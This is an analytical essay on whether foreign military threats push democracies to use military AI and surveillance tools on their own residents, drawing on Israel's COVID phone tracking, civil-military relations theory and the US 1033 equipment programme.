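# External military threat and the domestic use of military AI in democracies

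## What does it mean for a democracy to turn military AI inward?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to find, identify and track foreign enemies. Democracies that build such systems may later use them on their own residents, and a dangerous enemy abroad may make them more willing to do so. Israel took a step of this kind in March 2020, when its government ordered the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, to trace people who had been close to COVID-19 patients. The Shin Bet searched a secret counter-terrorism database, known in the Israeli press as "the Tool", that collects the location, call and browsing records of everyone in the country who uses a phone. The Health Ministry then texted the contacts to tell them to quarantine, as Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler and Rachel Aridor Hershkowitz explained in Brookings' *How Israel's COVID-19 mass surveillance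 operation works*.

The Tool holds metadata (records of who communicated, when, where and for how long, but not the content), and it was already 18 years old in 2020. Much of the evidence on this subject comes from tools of that generation. That evidence can show how officials behave when a new need arises and a system they set up for another purpose is already running, but it cannot show what happens when the system can also read the content of communications.

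### Threat, inward use and migration

An external threat is the danger, real or perceived, of attack by a foreign state or an armed group based abroad. An internal threat is a danger that a government believes comes from people inside its territory. Both definitions include perceived danger because governments act on what they believe.

External and internal threats overlap in practice, most obviously when a group abroad recruits residents. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary*, quoted a passage observing that the two are now linked, so that security information tends to form a single whole. The term "national security" does not help separate them, because governments use it so broadly. In *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (April 2020), the Israeli Supreme Court cited a deputy attorney general's explanation, given when the Shin Bet's statute was being drafted, that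 the term would cover an enemy state flooding Israel with counterfeit money. The court also noted that American strategy papers had applied it to natural disasters, drug trafficking and epidemics. A government's claim that national security is at stake is therefore weak evidence of an imminent attack from abroad.

Inward use means that any state body uses a tool on people inside the country. Migration is narrower. It is the move to inward use of a tool, dataset, method or organisation that the state developed against foreign enemies. The definition covers more than software because other things move too. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of crisis-management technology, lists algorithms, datasets, expertise, procurement models and organisational routines among the things that pass between military, police, border and humanitarian settings. Movement in the other direction,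 such as a flood-mapping system that may later support border surveillance, is not migration.

Some programmes, including the Tool, are hard to classify as inward or outward. The Tool collected records on everyone in Israel from the start, so its purpose changed in 2020 more than the people it covered. Foreign intelligence programmes pose a similar problem. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026) describes how American programmes collect large volumes of Americans' communications without a warrant, and how the government declines to call this mass domestic surveillance because Americans are not the targets. A sensible rule is to count the use as inward once an official searches the data for someone at home, or acts on what it holds about them, whoever the original target was.

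The scope of the label "mass domestic surveillance" is also disputed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, supported AI for lawful foreign intelligence but refused it for mass domestic surveillance in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 2026). But the US government excludes commercially available information from that category, such as phone locations that it buys from brokers without a warrant. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) argues that official reassurances therefore resolve very little. "Inward use" avoids this dispute because it depends only on whether the people being examined are inside the country.

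### Why democracies keep soldiers, spies and police apart

*The Armed Forces* (2022), a primer from DCAF, the Geneva Centre for Security Sector Governance, says armies need special control because they are the only part of the state that may use lethal force offensively. Armies normally handle national defence, but they may also help at home with floods, large public events and border control, and sometimes with criminal investigation or intelligence gathering. The primer warns that armies have often used internal security missions as a pretext for interfering in politics, in the worst cases by coup.

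In *The Dangers of Military Intervention in Civilian Law Enforcement*, Angeloni and Tremitiere (2026) contrast American soldiers, who train to use maximum force on foreign adversaries, with police officers, who train to calm a situation and respect limits on force and searches. They trace the American version of the rule against using soldiers as police partly to 1770, when British troops in Boston fired on a crowd and killed five colonists. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally keeps federal troops out of civilian law enforcement, but it has a large gap. The Act does not cover the National Guard, the part-time force that each state maintains, when the Guard answers to a governor, even if the federal government sets the mission and pays for it.

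The case for separating intelligence agencies from police is that an agency with both roles could watch anyone, for reasons it need not disclose, and then detain them. Police normally start an inquiry because they suspect someone, whereas intelligence agencies work in secret and may look for dangers that nobody has yet identified. *Surveillance by intelligence services* (2017), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, found that most EU member states keep the two organisationally separate, with Austria, Denmark, Finland and Ireland among the few exceptions. Agencies that work abroad often have even looser rules. In the United States, Executive Order 12333 lets the Defense Department collect information on foreign governments, organisations and persons, including terrorists and drug traffickers.

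These limits are not absolute. *Mapping Evolving Internal Roles of the Armed Forces* (Schnabel and Krupanski, 2012) examined 15 Western democracies and described internal roles ranging from disaster relief to domestic security, often under the command of civilian agencies. Soldiers filling sandbags, or even guarding a railway station, are therefore poor evidence that the limits have broken down. Data crosses these boundaries even more easily than people do, and rules that keep soldiers off the streets do not restrict it. German police and intelligence services have used shared databases since 2004, according to the EU agency. French rules give a "second circle" of police and security services access to some intelligence techniques, and in 2017 France added two prison-administration offices to that circle.

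### The tools

Face recognition software turns an image of a face into a set of numbers and looks for the closest match in a stored collection. Number-plate readers log each plate with the time and place, and the logs from enough readers form a record of where a car has been. Armies and police both want these technologies. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) mentions the humanitarian case for face recognition, which includes identifying fallen soldiers and documenting war crimes.

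Data-integration platforms link records from many databases into one searchable profile of a person or place. Intelligence agencies have used Gotham, made by the American company Palantir, to combine sources such as location, financial and social media data. The combined data can reveal someone's routines, contacts and regular journeys, which analysts call a "pattern of life". According to Just Security, such software typically joins two datasets by finding an identifier that appears in both, such as a name or phone number, and it can't link records that don't share one.

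Drone-video analysis picks out people and vehicles in more hours of aerial footage than any team could watch, so that an operator can follow them. The technique does not depend on whether the footage comes from a war zone.

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can read, summarise, search and draw inferences from unstructured material. They remove the need for a shared identifier to link a person's data. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had openly linked their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers condensed each person's posts into a profile, removed names, handles and links, and asked an LLM agent with web search to identify the person. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%), got 25 wrong and abstained on nearly all the others,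 at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

The 67% figure is probably too high for real pseudonymous accounts, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, because people who publish their own names are easier to find than people who hide. The error rate matters as much. About one in ten of the names the agent offered was wrong, which is tolerable in a research project but much less so on a watchlist. Lermen and colleagues also point out that a skilled investigator would spot the same clues, but would take hours instead of minutes. Most people used to be protected because nobody would spend that much time on them.

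An analyst can also start from a trait and search for everyone who has it. Just Security gives the example of asking who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against US immigration enforcement.

### What migration is not

Police forces often buy surveillance products without help from an army. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that several American police departments have deployed predictive policing systems in partnership with private companies. According to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), face recognition grew over decades out of open academic research and reached armies, police and border agencies by several routes. A police force that buys face recognition off the shelf is engaged in inward use, even though the technology did not migrate from the military.

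The distinction matters for the question of external threat, even if it can look pedantic to someone whose face is in the system. If every police purchase of AI counted as migration, any country whose police buy AI would seem to be evidence that military AI moves into domestic use, including countries with no significant external enemy.

The hard cases involve a company that sells to both military or intelligence agencies and domestic law enforcement. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), for example, uses a Palantir tool called FALCON-SA to link government and commercial records. This counts as migration if the tool carries over software, data or methods from Palantir's intelligence work, but not if the two merely share a supplier. The armed forces can also be targets of surveillance. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. military building resilience against emerging OPSEC risks from automated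 surveillance networks*, reported that spreading networks of cameras and sensors now pose a security risk to American forces because AI helps adversaries exploit them.

Deploying troops at home is also distinct from turning military AI inward, since it need not involve any AI system. In 2025 President Trump used soldiers to police protests in six American cities, and by Just Security's count over 8,000 Guard members and Marines were involved. This is some evidence of a government's willingness to use its armed forces at home. But most theories of civil-military relations concern soldiers and their commanders, so their predictions may not carry over to software. Deploying troops requires thousands of people to cooperate in public, whereas a handful of people can search a database, and those whose records they search may never find out.

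### Five questions for every case

Countries differ in so many ways that comparison needs a fixed set of questions.

1. **How strong was the threat, and of what kind?** An army on the border, a terrorist network and a hostile intelligence service call for different tools. The measure should be something other than the government's own word, such as attacks, deaths or troops in range.
2. **What tool moved?** It may have been a dataset, a piece of software, a method or a whole unit. The answer also shows how far the case bears on AI.
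3. **Who moved it?** The push can come from elected leaders, from the agency that owns the tool, from police who want it or from a company with something to sell. Civilian control, the condition in which elected civilians decide and the armed forces obey even when they disagree, does not by itself prevent inward use. In Israel it was the elected cabinet that pressed for phone tracking, and the head of the Shin Bet who pleaded to be left out of it.
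4. **On whom did the state use it?** Possible answers include everyone, suspects, an ethnic or religious minority, and the government's opponents. The Israeli Supreme Court's worry was about residents who meant the state no harm.
5. **What stopped or slowed it?** Courts, legislators, a company's refusal, expense and public anger are all candidates, as is a sunset clause, which ends a legal power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Sometimes nothing did.

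### Cause, pretext or coincidence

When police in a country that faces a serious enemy acquire military software, the threat may be the cause, in the sense that without it officials would not have wanted the tool at home or the public would not have tolerated it. The threat may also be a pretext, if officials wanted the tool for other reasons and the enemy gave them a justification or a legal power. Or the timing may be a coincidence, if the software had become cheap and good enough that police would have acquired it anyway. AI makes coincidence a more plausible explanation than it used to be, because it cuts the cost and labour of surveillance for all states, whether or not they face a threat.

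The choice of targets helps show whether an external threat is the cause of domestic use, a pretext for it or a coincidence. If the enemy is a foreign network and the people under surveillance have plausible links to it, cause is a reasonable reading. If they are mainly protesters, pretext looks more likely. Just Security warns of such a pretext in the United States, where the administration has designated foreign groups as terrorist organisations, opening a way to investigate Americans with even a thin connection to them. A plan that predates the threat also points to pretext, while a use that outlasts the threat shows at least that something else helped sustain it. The best check for coincidence is whether police in a safe country with the same technology do the same things. If they do, the threat explains little of the domestic use.

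Real cases mix the three. A threat can be perfectly genuine and still be convenient.

An external threat can also have an early, indirect effect. Israel was the only Western democracy to enlist its spy agency against the virus, Justice Isaac Amit wrote in a 2021 ruling quoted by Michigan Public (2021). This may suggest that living under threat makes a society more tolerant of such measures, but Justice Daphne Barak-Erez cautioned in the same case that other countries may have held back for different reasons, including technical limits. Perhaps they would have done the same if they had owned a database like the Shin Bet's "Tool". On that reading, the threat led Israel to build the database, and by 2020 having it was enough for the state to use it against the virus. Tamar Hostovsky Brandes wrote in Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) that having the Shin Bet's system available also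 weakened the government's motive to develop a civilian one.

Secrecy distorts the record further. Researchers can count only the programmes they know about. Few senior Israeli politicians, let alone the public, knew that the Tool existed before the pandemic, so even a careful survey of democracies in 2019 would have missed it.

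## Does a foreign enemy keep the military facing outward or bring it home?

Political scientists have argued since 1941 about what a dangerous foreign enemy does to a democracy at home. Some expect the enemy to keep soldiers busy abroad and obedient to elected leaders. Others expect lasting danger to concentrate power in the military or the head of government. The classic texts predate modern AI and mostly concern coups, budgets and generals, so they apply only partly to surveillance software.

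### Why an outside enemy may keep soldiers obedient

The end of the Cold War left the United States and Russia in much less danger, and yet civilians in both countries found their officers harder to control. Desch (1999), in *Civilian Control of the Military*, explained this by asking where threats come from. The book's test of control is who gets their way when civilian leaders and officers want different things. Control is firm if civilians usually prevail and weak if officers usually do, so a coup is only the extreme case. The prediction for each combination of threats, with some of the book's own cases, is as follows:

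| | High external threat | Low external threat |
|---|---|---|
| **High internal threat** | Poor (Germany 1914–18, France during the Algerian war) | Worst (Argentina, Brazil and Chile under military rule) |
| **Low internal threat** | Good (United States 1948–89) | Mixed (United States after 1989) |

The argument that a foreign enemy keeps the military facing outward rests on a finding from sociology that a common danger can unite a divided group. A foreign enemy threatens the army along with everyone else. This danger tends to bring leaders with national security experience to power, and other politicians rally behind them. These leaders need the army to win, so they let officers run technical military matters in return for staying out of politics, which the political scientist Samuel Huntington called "objective control". Officers set aside their own quarrels and focus on the foreign enemy.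 They also need the whole population's support in a major war, and they won't have it if the army has recently repressed the population.

An internal threat mostly has the opposite effects. Civilian factions compete for the army's support and try to make it resemble them ("subjective control"). If officers come to see the state and society as a danger to the army, they unite against both, as they did in Chile in 1973. Desch thinks civilian control will probably survive an internal threat that leaves the army alone. That control is in danger when officers fear for the army's budget, autonomy, cohesion or survival.

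In two of the four cells, a state faces both foreign and internal threats, or neither. Its officers then get mixed signals, so the threats alone do not determine the outcome and military doctrine matters more. Doctrine determines which forces a state uses, how and where. It shapes how the army trains and organises and how officers understand their job, and it can give civilians and officers a shared view of the world. When both threats are high, Desch expects firm civilian control if doctrine directs the army at the foreign enemy, and weaker control if it directs the army at problems inside the country.

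The evidence is 23 cases from eight countries, counting Russia with the Soviet Union. The cases are not fully independent because the same countries recur, and they reveal little about settled democracies because several of the countries were dictatorships. The book claims only that success in these cases would give the theory "at least a modicum of credibility".

Kuehn and Levy (2021) reached a different answer in *Mobilizing Force*, using ten country studies of democracies. They argue that a threat has no fixed political effect, because politicians, officers and journalists first have to interpret it. They found that a severe external threat gives the armed forces more autonomy when the government "militarises" the threat, that is, persuades the public to accept military force as the normal response. But if preparing for war demands large sacrifices, the groups that bear them watch the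 army more closely, and civilian control improves.

The chapter on the United States, by Alice Hunt Friend and Lizamaria Arias, describes what can happen when war requires little sacrifice. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave up much of its own influence, and governments came to prefer special operations that risked few American lives. Friend and Arias conclude that both changes weakened accountability. AI could weaken it too if it lets a state fight or conduct surveillance with fewer people, since fewer families would then have a reason to ask questions. However, this is an inference from evidence about soldiers, not AI, and the American evidence concerns wars abroad.

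### Who gains power when the danger lasts

*The Garrison State* (Lasswell 1941) makes the opposite prediction about external threat. It considers the possibility that the world was moving towards states in which soldiers, whom Lasswell called "specialists on violence", were the most powerful group. He attributed this to the bomber. Once aircraft could kill people far behind the front, danger no longer fell mainly on soldiers, and everything from factory output to public morale became part of a country's ability to fight. Soldiers would therefore learn management and propaganda and use both to run the rest of society.

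Lasswell expected this state to turn on its own people. Everyone would have a duty to work, and forced labour would fall mainly on unskilled workers and on rivals of the ruling group who had come under suspicion. Legislatures would disappear. Rulers would use war scares to keep the public willing to go without consumer goods, and when the scares wore off they would want some actual fighting. The article also suggests that people trained to react instantly to an enemy abroad come to react with the same alarm to threats at home.

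Lasswell called the garrison state a picture of the probable and "no dogmatic forecast". The great powers had often given their armed forces enormous authority in emergencies, but he didn't count those cases as garrison states, because the authority was temporary and the public had not accepted it as normal.

The Cold War was close to an ideal test of the idea. The United States faced a nuclear-armed rival for decades, and its elections and legislature survived. Friedberg (2000), in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, asked why. He grants that the American state was bigger and stronger in 1950 than in 1930, but argues that it was much smaller than many influential people at the time thought it had to be. He traced how the government raised money and manpower and how it directed arms production, military research and supporting industries, mostly between 1945 and 1961. In each area, the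 serious alternatives would have made the state more intrusive, and they lost.

Friedberg gives most of the credit to institutions and ideas. The separation of powers obstructed anyone who wanted to centralise, and distrust of the state was sincere enough that some of the highest officials held back their own government. A rival explanation is that nuclear weapons made a large state unnecessary. He replies that other strategies for the nuclear age had powerful backers in Washington, and that the Soviet Union responded to the same weapons very differently.

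Friedberg's argument answers Lasswell well on taxes, conscription and industry, but much less well on surveillance. Friedberg says the Cold War's effects on American domestic politics and law are not his main subject. The burdens he studied were visible and expensive, so taxpayers, conscripts and companies had reason to resist them. A secret search of phone records gives its targets no such reason. A country could therefore avoid a garrison economy and still watch its residents closely.

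Douglas Gibler's *Outside-In* (2010) argues that threats to a state's homeland territory increase the power of political leaders rather than soldiers. People who fear occupation look to their leader for protection, and the opposition then has strong incentives to support the leader too. The leader uses this period of agreement to remove "veto points", the institutions that can block later policy changes. Meanwhile, the state needs a large land army to hold its border, and the government can use that army for repression at home.

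In *The Territorial Peace*, Gibler extends the claim to democracies, where he also expects power to move towards the leader. India and Pakistan have fought over Kashmir since 1947, and he calls India a rare exception because most states in that position end up like Pakistan, with army-backed rule by an elite. *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, by Karreth, Tir and Gibler, uses the same mechanism to explain why some democracies collapse. Even a threat that has not led to fighting can strengthen leaders and weaken democratic institutions.

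The causation may run the other way, because strong rulers may pick more fights over borders. Gibler therefore measures the threat by signs that come before a war, including troop increases by neighbours, their claims on land and past conflicts over it. This helps, although a neighbour may be arming in response to the ruler.

Because the theory covers only threats to territory, it is easy to test. It predicts strong centralisation in Israel and South Korea, which have faced hostile armies at their borders, and little in the United States, which has no neighbour trying to take its land. If American leaders gained lasting powers over residents after terrorist attacks, something other than territorial threat can also centralise power.

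### When the government does not know how large the threat is

An army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Scholars usually conclude that a larger foreign threat raises the risk of a coup because it requires a larger army. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) tested this reasoning with a formal model and found that it overlooks the fact that officers who seize power must then face the foreign enemy themselves.

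In the model, a ruler gives a general an army of strength *s*, which is the general's competence multiplied by the army's resources. The general chooses between loyalty and a coup, and then whoever is in charge must fight off a threat of size *T*. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its strength divided by the two sides' combined strength. The ruler's guard has a strength of 1. Ruling is worth 1, serving as a loyal general is worth *b*, and attempting a coup lowers the general's payoff by *c*.

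A loyal general therefore expects *b* × *s*/(*s* + *T*). A rebel has to win twice, first against the guard and then against the enemy, and expects *s*/(*s* + 1) × *s*/(*s* + *T*) − *c*. Comparing the two shows that the general stays loyal when

*T* ≥ (*s*/*c*) × [*s*/(*s* + 1) − *b* − *c*].

McMahon and Slantchev graph their model with *b* = 0.25, *c* = 0.30 and a competence of 16. With these values, the ruler's best army against a threat of 4 has a strength of 4. The general expects 0.125 from loyalty and 0.10 from a coup, so stays loyal. If the ruler builds that army by mistake when the threat is only 1, the general expects 0.20 from loyalty and 0.34 from a coup, so rebels. A ruler who knew the threat was 1 would have kept the army's strength at about 2.2, below the militarily ideal level of 3, and the general would have stayed loyal.

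McMahon and Slantchev partly support Desch's argument, because they argue that large threats make officers more loyal. But in their account, a ruler who knows the size of a threat can always adjust the army to keep it loyal, so the size of the threat alone doesn't cause coups. Coups happen when the ruler overestimates the threat and the general knows it is smaller. They expect such disagreements to be most common in long periods of peace, when nobody has recently tested the enemy. They also question the sharp distinction between foreign and domestic threats, counting any danger from outside the government as "external", including an insurgency. They leave open whether foreign and domestic threats differ in how uncertain they are.

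Their model ends once the threat has been faced, but they suggest that a ruler left with a strong army and no enemy could be in serious danger, and might prefer to keep a conflict going.

Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, objects that officers can also be disloyal by standing aside while an uprising succeeds. Competent armies often survive a change of regime, so they have little reason to save the ruler. Paine argues that a competent army stays loyal only when a radical movement threatens the whole elite. His argument concerns dictators, and coups are unlikely in most established democracies, so neither model has much direct bearing on Israel or the United States.

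The point about information probably carries over better than the point about coups. McMahon and Slantchev assume that the military knows more about the enemy than its political leaders do, because assessing enemies is its job. The same is true of intelligence agencies. When an agency asks for a larger database or better search software, the minister who decides may have to rely on that agency's estimate of the danger. If the estimate is too high, the country would end up with more surveillance capacity than it needs and a lasting temptation to use it for other purposes. This is an extrapolation, but Israel did put its "Tool" to a second use in 2020.

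### Obedient soldiers can still face inward

None of this directly explains domestic use. Desch set out to explain whether soldiers obey, and an obedient army will also obey an order to help watch residents. Desch rejects judging civilian control by whether soldiers stick to military matters, because civilians sometimes ask them to do other things. The test is instead whether civilians prevail when the two sides disagree, and Israel's cabinet passed it by having a reluctant Shin Bet track phones. Desch argues that civilian control is necessary for liberty at home, but it is clearly not sufficient.

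Desch and Gibler can both be right about external threat, despite seeming to disagree, because they measure different things. The problem is worse if they are, since a country under serious threat could have soldiers who obey elected leaders and few institutions able to stop those leaders. It would look healthy if measured by obedience, but its leaders could easily order the military to act at home.

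The officers' reluctance to work at home offers some protection, and part of that reluctance is practical. The sociologist Stanislaw Andreski, whom Desch quotes, argued that using an army internally makes it worse at war, and that an army fresh from an intense war is a less dependable tool of repression. Training takes time, and a brigade cannot guard a border and patrol a city at once. These limits apply less to software. Programs that link phone records or search messages for a suspect abroad work in much the same way on a suspect at home, and they can be copied without removing them from the front. An enemy that keeps the troops busy may therefore do little to prevent their software from being used at home. The economists Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall call the return of foreign methods of control the "boomerang effect", and it can happen without any soldier disobeying.

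The law professor Rosa Brooks goes further and doubts that scholars should still focus on the relationship between generals and politicians. Brooks (2025) argues in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* that the field inherited its central assumption from the eighteenth century, when armies and militias had a near-monopoly on large-scale coercion. Today the CIA carries out raids and drone strikes, private contractors guard bases and run detention facilities, and police use predictive software and surveillance technology first deployed against terrorists. Brooks thinks these police technologies owe as much to civilian counter-terrorism as to the military.

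The usual indicators show no military takeover. American defence spending fell from 4.5% of GDP in 2009 to 2.7% in 2024, and the active-duty force is about the size it was 25 years ago. In 2025 President Trump dismissed a series of senior officers, which Brooks takes as proof that civilians were firmly in charge. Yet her main example of coercion, also from 2025, involved no soldiers. A small team of computer experts at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body led at first by Elon Musk, took control of federal payroll, personnel and data systems. It used AI and other tools to put thousands of employees on leave and freeze billions of dollars in spending.

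Brooks argues persuasively that military obedience is a poor measure of freedom, but she says less about foreign enemies. DOGE did not arise from an external threat, and some of her other examples, such as ransomware gangs and home-made viruses, are dangers to the state rather than powers it holds. Her argument therefore suggests watching the powers of civilian agencies and companies, as well as the army's, when a threat rises, but it does not predict whether those powers will grow. Lindy Heinecken's chapter on South Africa, in Kuehn and Levy's book, similarly argues that when police and other non-military bodies militarise, the challenge is to control all the state's means of violence, not just the army.

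### An enemy with helpers inside the country

The theories diverge most when a government believes that a foreign enemy has helpers among its own residents. Harris Mylonas and Scott Radnitz call such people a "fifth column", meaning domestic individuals or groups who work with external rivals against the national interest. *Harris Mylonas co-authors article on Putin's renewed "fifth columns" warnings* (George Washington University's Elliott School, 2022) quotes that definition and notes that leaders inside and outside Russia have long used the accusation to rally support. *Enemies Within* (Mylonas and Radnitz, 2022) connects such accusations to the persecution of ethnic and religious minorities and political dissidents. Foreign states do recruit residents, so some accusations are true, but the label can also spread suspicion from a few agents to everyone who shares their religion, language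 or politics.

This case is awkward for Desch's theory because it moves a state from the best cell of the table towards an indeterminate one, where the outcome would depend on whether doctrine keeps the army focused on the border. If the supposed helpers threaten the state but not the army, his argument suggests that officers will stay obedient and elected leaders can order the search for traitors. Lasswell's account fits the case better, because his rulers need suspects and his alarmed public tends to assume that anyone punished must be guilty.

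Friedberg's restraints look less reliable here. Distrust of government was strongest where the state's demands fell on many people, and he notes that many southern Democrats who opposed federal power were also racists. Such people could resist a tax on everyone yet accept surveillance of a minority. Gibler expects territorial threats to make people less tolerant of those who do not conform to the majority's interests, and to leave the opposition little room to object. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, an enemy's helpers at home add to the size of the threat. But their number is hard to know, and in the model, trouble starts when a government and its guardians disagree about how large a threat is.

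Countries that believe they face an internal enemy do not always deploy the army at home. Kuehn and Levy's contributors describe very different responses to domestic terrorism in France and Spain. France sent soldiers to patrol its cities, and the military took on police work in exchange for more resources. Spain left the fight against Basque and Islamist terrorists to its police, intelligence services and paramilitary Guardia Civil. It had strong civilian agencies, and after decades of dictatorship under Franco, many Spaniards would not accept soldiers in domestic affairs.

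Brooks makes no predictions about the level of threat and so is not included below. The entries on suspected residents extend the arguments of Desch, Friedberg, and McMahon and Slantchev beyond what they wrote.

| | Foreign threat rises | Foreign threat falls | Government blames residents for helping the enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desch | Soldiers look abroad and obey civilians | Control weakens and disputes with officers grow | Depends on doctrine; control weakens if the army turns to enemies at home |
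| Lasswell | If danger lasts, soldiers gain power and coercion at home increases | Rulers look for new scares, or for fighting | Suspects become targets of forced labour and scapegoats |
| Friedberg | The state grows, but institutions and distrust of government limit it | Pressure to expand the state eases | Limits hold less well if the suspects are unpopular |
| Gibler | If territory is at stake, leaders gain power and checks on them weaken | Politics becomes more liberal and democratic | Intolerance grows and the opposition stays quiet |
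| McMahon and Slantchev | Soldiers stay loyal if the ruler knows the size of the threat | A strong army without an enemy may endanger the ruler | Risk rises if nobody agrees how many helpers there are |
| Kuehn and Levy | The army gains autonomy if the government militarises the threat, unless war demands wide sacrifice | The army loses autonomy as society demilitarises | Control weakens if soldiers deploy at home, and less if police handle the threat |

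## How do military tools reach domestic agencies, and what does AI change?

Theories of civil-military relations address who holds power in a threatened country, but not how tools that armies built for use against foreign enemies reach the police. The boomerang effect is an attempt to explain this transfer. Its best-studied examples are rifles, armoured vehicles and cameras, which all predate modern AI, so they mainly help to show which steps in the transfer AI makes unnecessary.

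### The boomerang effect

Coyne and Hall, in *Tyranny Comes Home* (2018), start with coercive intervention abroad, in which a government tries to change outcomes in another society and spends resources on suppressing resistance from people there who oppose the change. Occupying a country, sponsoring a coup, and preparing to do either all count. The theory applies whatever the government's motive and whether or not the intervention succeeds.

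A government working abroad escapes most of the courts, voters and laws that restrain it at home. *Perfecting tyranny*, the 2014 article in which Coyne and Hall set out the theory, therefore describes foreign interventions as a testing ground for new ways of controlling a population. The methods then come home through three channels. First, soldiers and officials learn to run informants or suppress unrest, and some take those skills into police forces, security firms or other parts of government. Second, an institution that has spent years controlling foreigners starts to treat its methods as normal. Third, the equipment and technology, which Coyne and Hall call physical capital, are brought home too.

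Reason's *How Foreign Policy Changes Domestic Policy*, which discusses the 2014 article, lists a fourth channel, the centralisation of power in the national government. In the book, concentrated power is instead one of two conditions that allow the other channels to work. The other, according to O'Connor's review of the book, is public fear. Coyne and Hall think the United States is especially exposed because its laws do little to limit officials in foreign policy.

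In this theory, an external threat therefore matters mostly as a source of fear. Intervention starts the process, and countries often intervene where they are in little danger. Several of the book's histories begin with the Philippine-American War, when Filipino rebels were no threat to American cities. If Coyne and Hall are right, a safe country that intervenes often will still import methods of control. The theory explains less about a country that only prepares for an invasion.

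Military tools can take anywhere from months to decades to reach domestic agencies, according to O'Connor, and the transfer can be reversed at a cost. Reason quotes Coyne and Hall describing their theory as "one of stickiness and not necessarily of permanence". Their theory is weaker than the ratchet claim that powers gained in an emergency are never fully given back.

Coyne and Hall also distinguish the scale of government, such as its budget and staff, from its scope, the range of things it can do to people. Scope can grow while the budget stays flat, especially when technology makes surveillance cheaper. Friedberg's evidence that America avoided becoming a garrison state was mostly about scale, so his argument is compatible with the boomerang effect.

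### Cases that had already come home

The book applies the theory to surveillance, militarised police, drones and torture. Coyne and Hall say they chose these topics for their relevance today, and that the cases illustrate the theory rather than test it. Cohen (2019), in the *Tyranny Comes Home* symposium, asked why they chose these four and whether the theory might also explain mass incarceration.

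All four methods had already come home, so studying only them cannot show how often methods do so, or whether fear and concentrated power made the difference. A fair test would list every method of control that the United States had used abroad since, say, 1898, and count how many later appeared at home. It would also look for domestic methods that did not originate abroad.

Some military tools have stayed out of domestic use, or at least out of one major route to it. The Defense Logistics Agency's *LESO/1033 Program FAQs* list tanks, armed drones, explosives and guns of .50 calibre and above among the items the Pentagon will not pass to police. Such cases are hard to count against the theory because it allows for long time lags, so a defender can always reply that the tool has not come back yet. The channels still describe well how a method reaches domestic agencies when it does.

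### Surplus weapons and the end of the Cold War

The best-documented example of the equipment channel is the 1033 programme, which gives police forces property that the American military no longer needs. The Congressional Research Service's *The "1033 Program," Department of Defense Support to Law Enforcement* (2014) traces it to 1988, when Congress made the Defense Department the lead agency for detecting drug shipments by air and sea. The following year, Congress let the department give surplus property, including small arms and ammunition, to federal and state agencies for use against drugs. This power was due to expire in September 1992, but Congress extended it to 1997. In 1996, Congress made the power permanent and opened the programme to all law enforcement work, with priority for counter-drug and counter-terrorism requests.

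The Conversation's *Police with lots of military gear kill civilians more often*, by the political scientist Casey Delehanty, points out that in 1988 the Cold War was ending and the military was shrinking, while police felt overwhelmed by the drug war. Weapons bought to counter a foreign threat became surplus as that threat declined, and the demand for them came from a threat the government saw at home. This does not fit a simple account in which a dangerous enemy abroad leads a country to use military tools at home.

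The Defense Logistics Agency reports that the programme had about 6,500 participating law enforcement agencies in July 2026 and has transferred $7.6 billion of property since 1990. That figure is what the military originally paid, sometimes decades ago, so the property's current value is much lower. In 2019, 92% of what the agency issued was ordinary property it would sell to anyone, such as hand tools, sleeping bags and office equipment. Weapons normally make up about 5% and tactical vehicles under 1%. Even so, *Militarization and police violence* (Delehanty, Mewhirter and colleagues, 2017) cites 79,288 assault rifles, more than 600 mine-resistant vehicles and 205 grenade launchers between 2006 and April 2014.

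The programme is probably a poor route for AI, because the agency removes military technology such as communication equipment from vehicles and aircraft before police receive them. Police still seem to receive some surveillance technology this way. In testimony on an Oregon bill about military equipment, Cole (2021) asked legislators to make the bill cover biometric identity systems like one that the Douglas County sheriff had acquired.

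### What the equipment did to policing

Delehanty and colleagues tested whether military equipment makes police more violent. They used counties in Connecticut, Maine, Nevada and New Hampshire, the only states for which they had usable data on police killings. They examined whether the value of the equipment a county's police received in one year predicted how many people they killed in the next, after adjusting for income, population, Black population, violent crime and drug use. Across 390 county-year observations, the expected number of killings a year was 0.287 in a county that received no equipment and 0.656 in one that received the maximum, an increase of about 129%.

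Police who expect trouble might both order more weapons and kill more people, so the two could rise together even if the weapons had no effect. Delehanty and colleagues tried to address this by also counting the dogs that police killed, reasoning that police don't order weapons because they expect to encounter dogs. The expected number of dogs killed rose from 0.009 to 0.161 a year over the same range. This check helps, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because a department that raids a lot of homes will want more equipment and will also encounter more dogs.

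Politicians were more interested in the opposite claim, that the equipment reduces crime. Two economics papers published in 2017 supported it, and the Justice Department cited them that year when the Trump administration lifted President Obama's limits on the programme.

Mummolo (2018), in *Militarization fails to enhance police safety or reduce crime*, studied police SWAT teams because the records of military equipment transfers looked incomplete. These teams often have advanced combat training and a command structure modelled on special forces, so they show police adopting military organisation rather than military equipment. For a few years, Maryland required its police to record every SWAT deployment, which gave Mummolo data on about 8,200 deployments. About 91% were to serve search warrants, and under 5% involved someone barricaded against the police. Teams deployed more often in areas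 with larger shares of Black residents, and this held after adjusting for local crime in the three large agencies that published detailed crime data.

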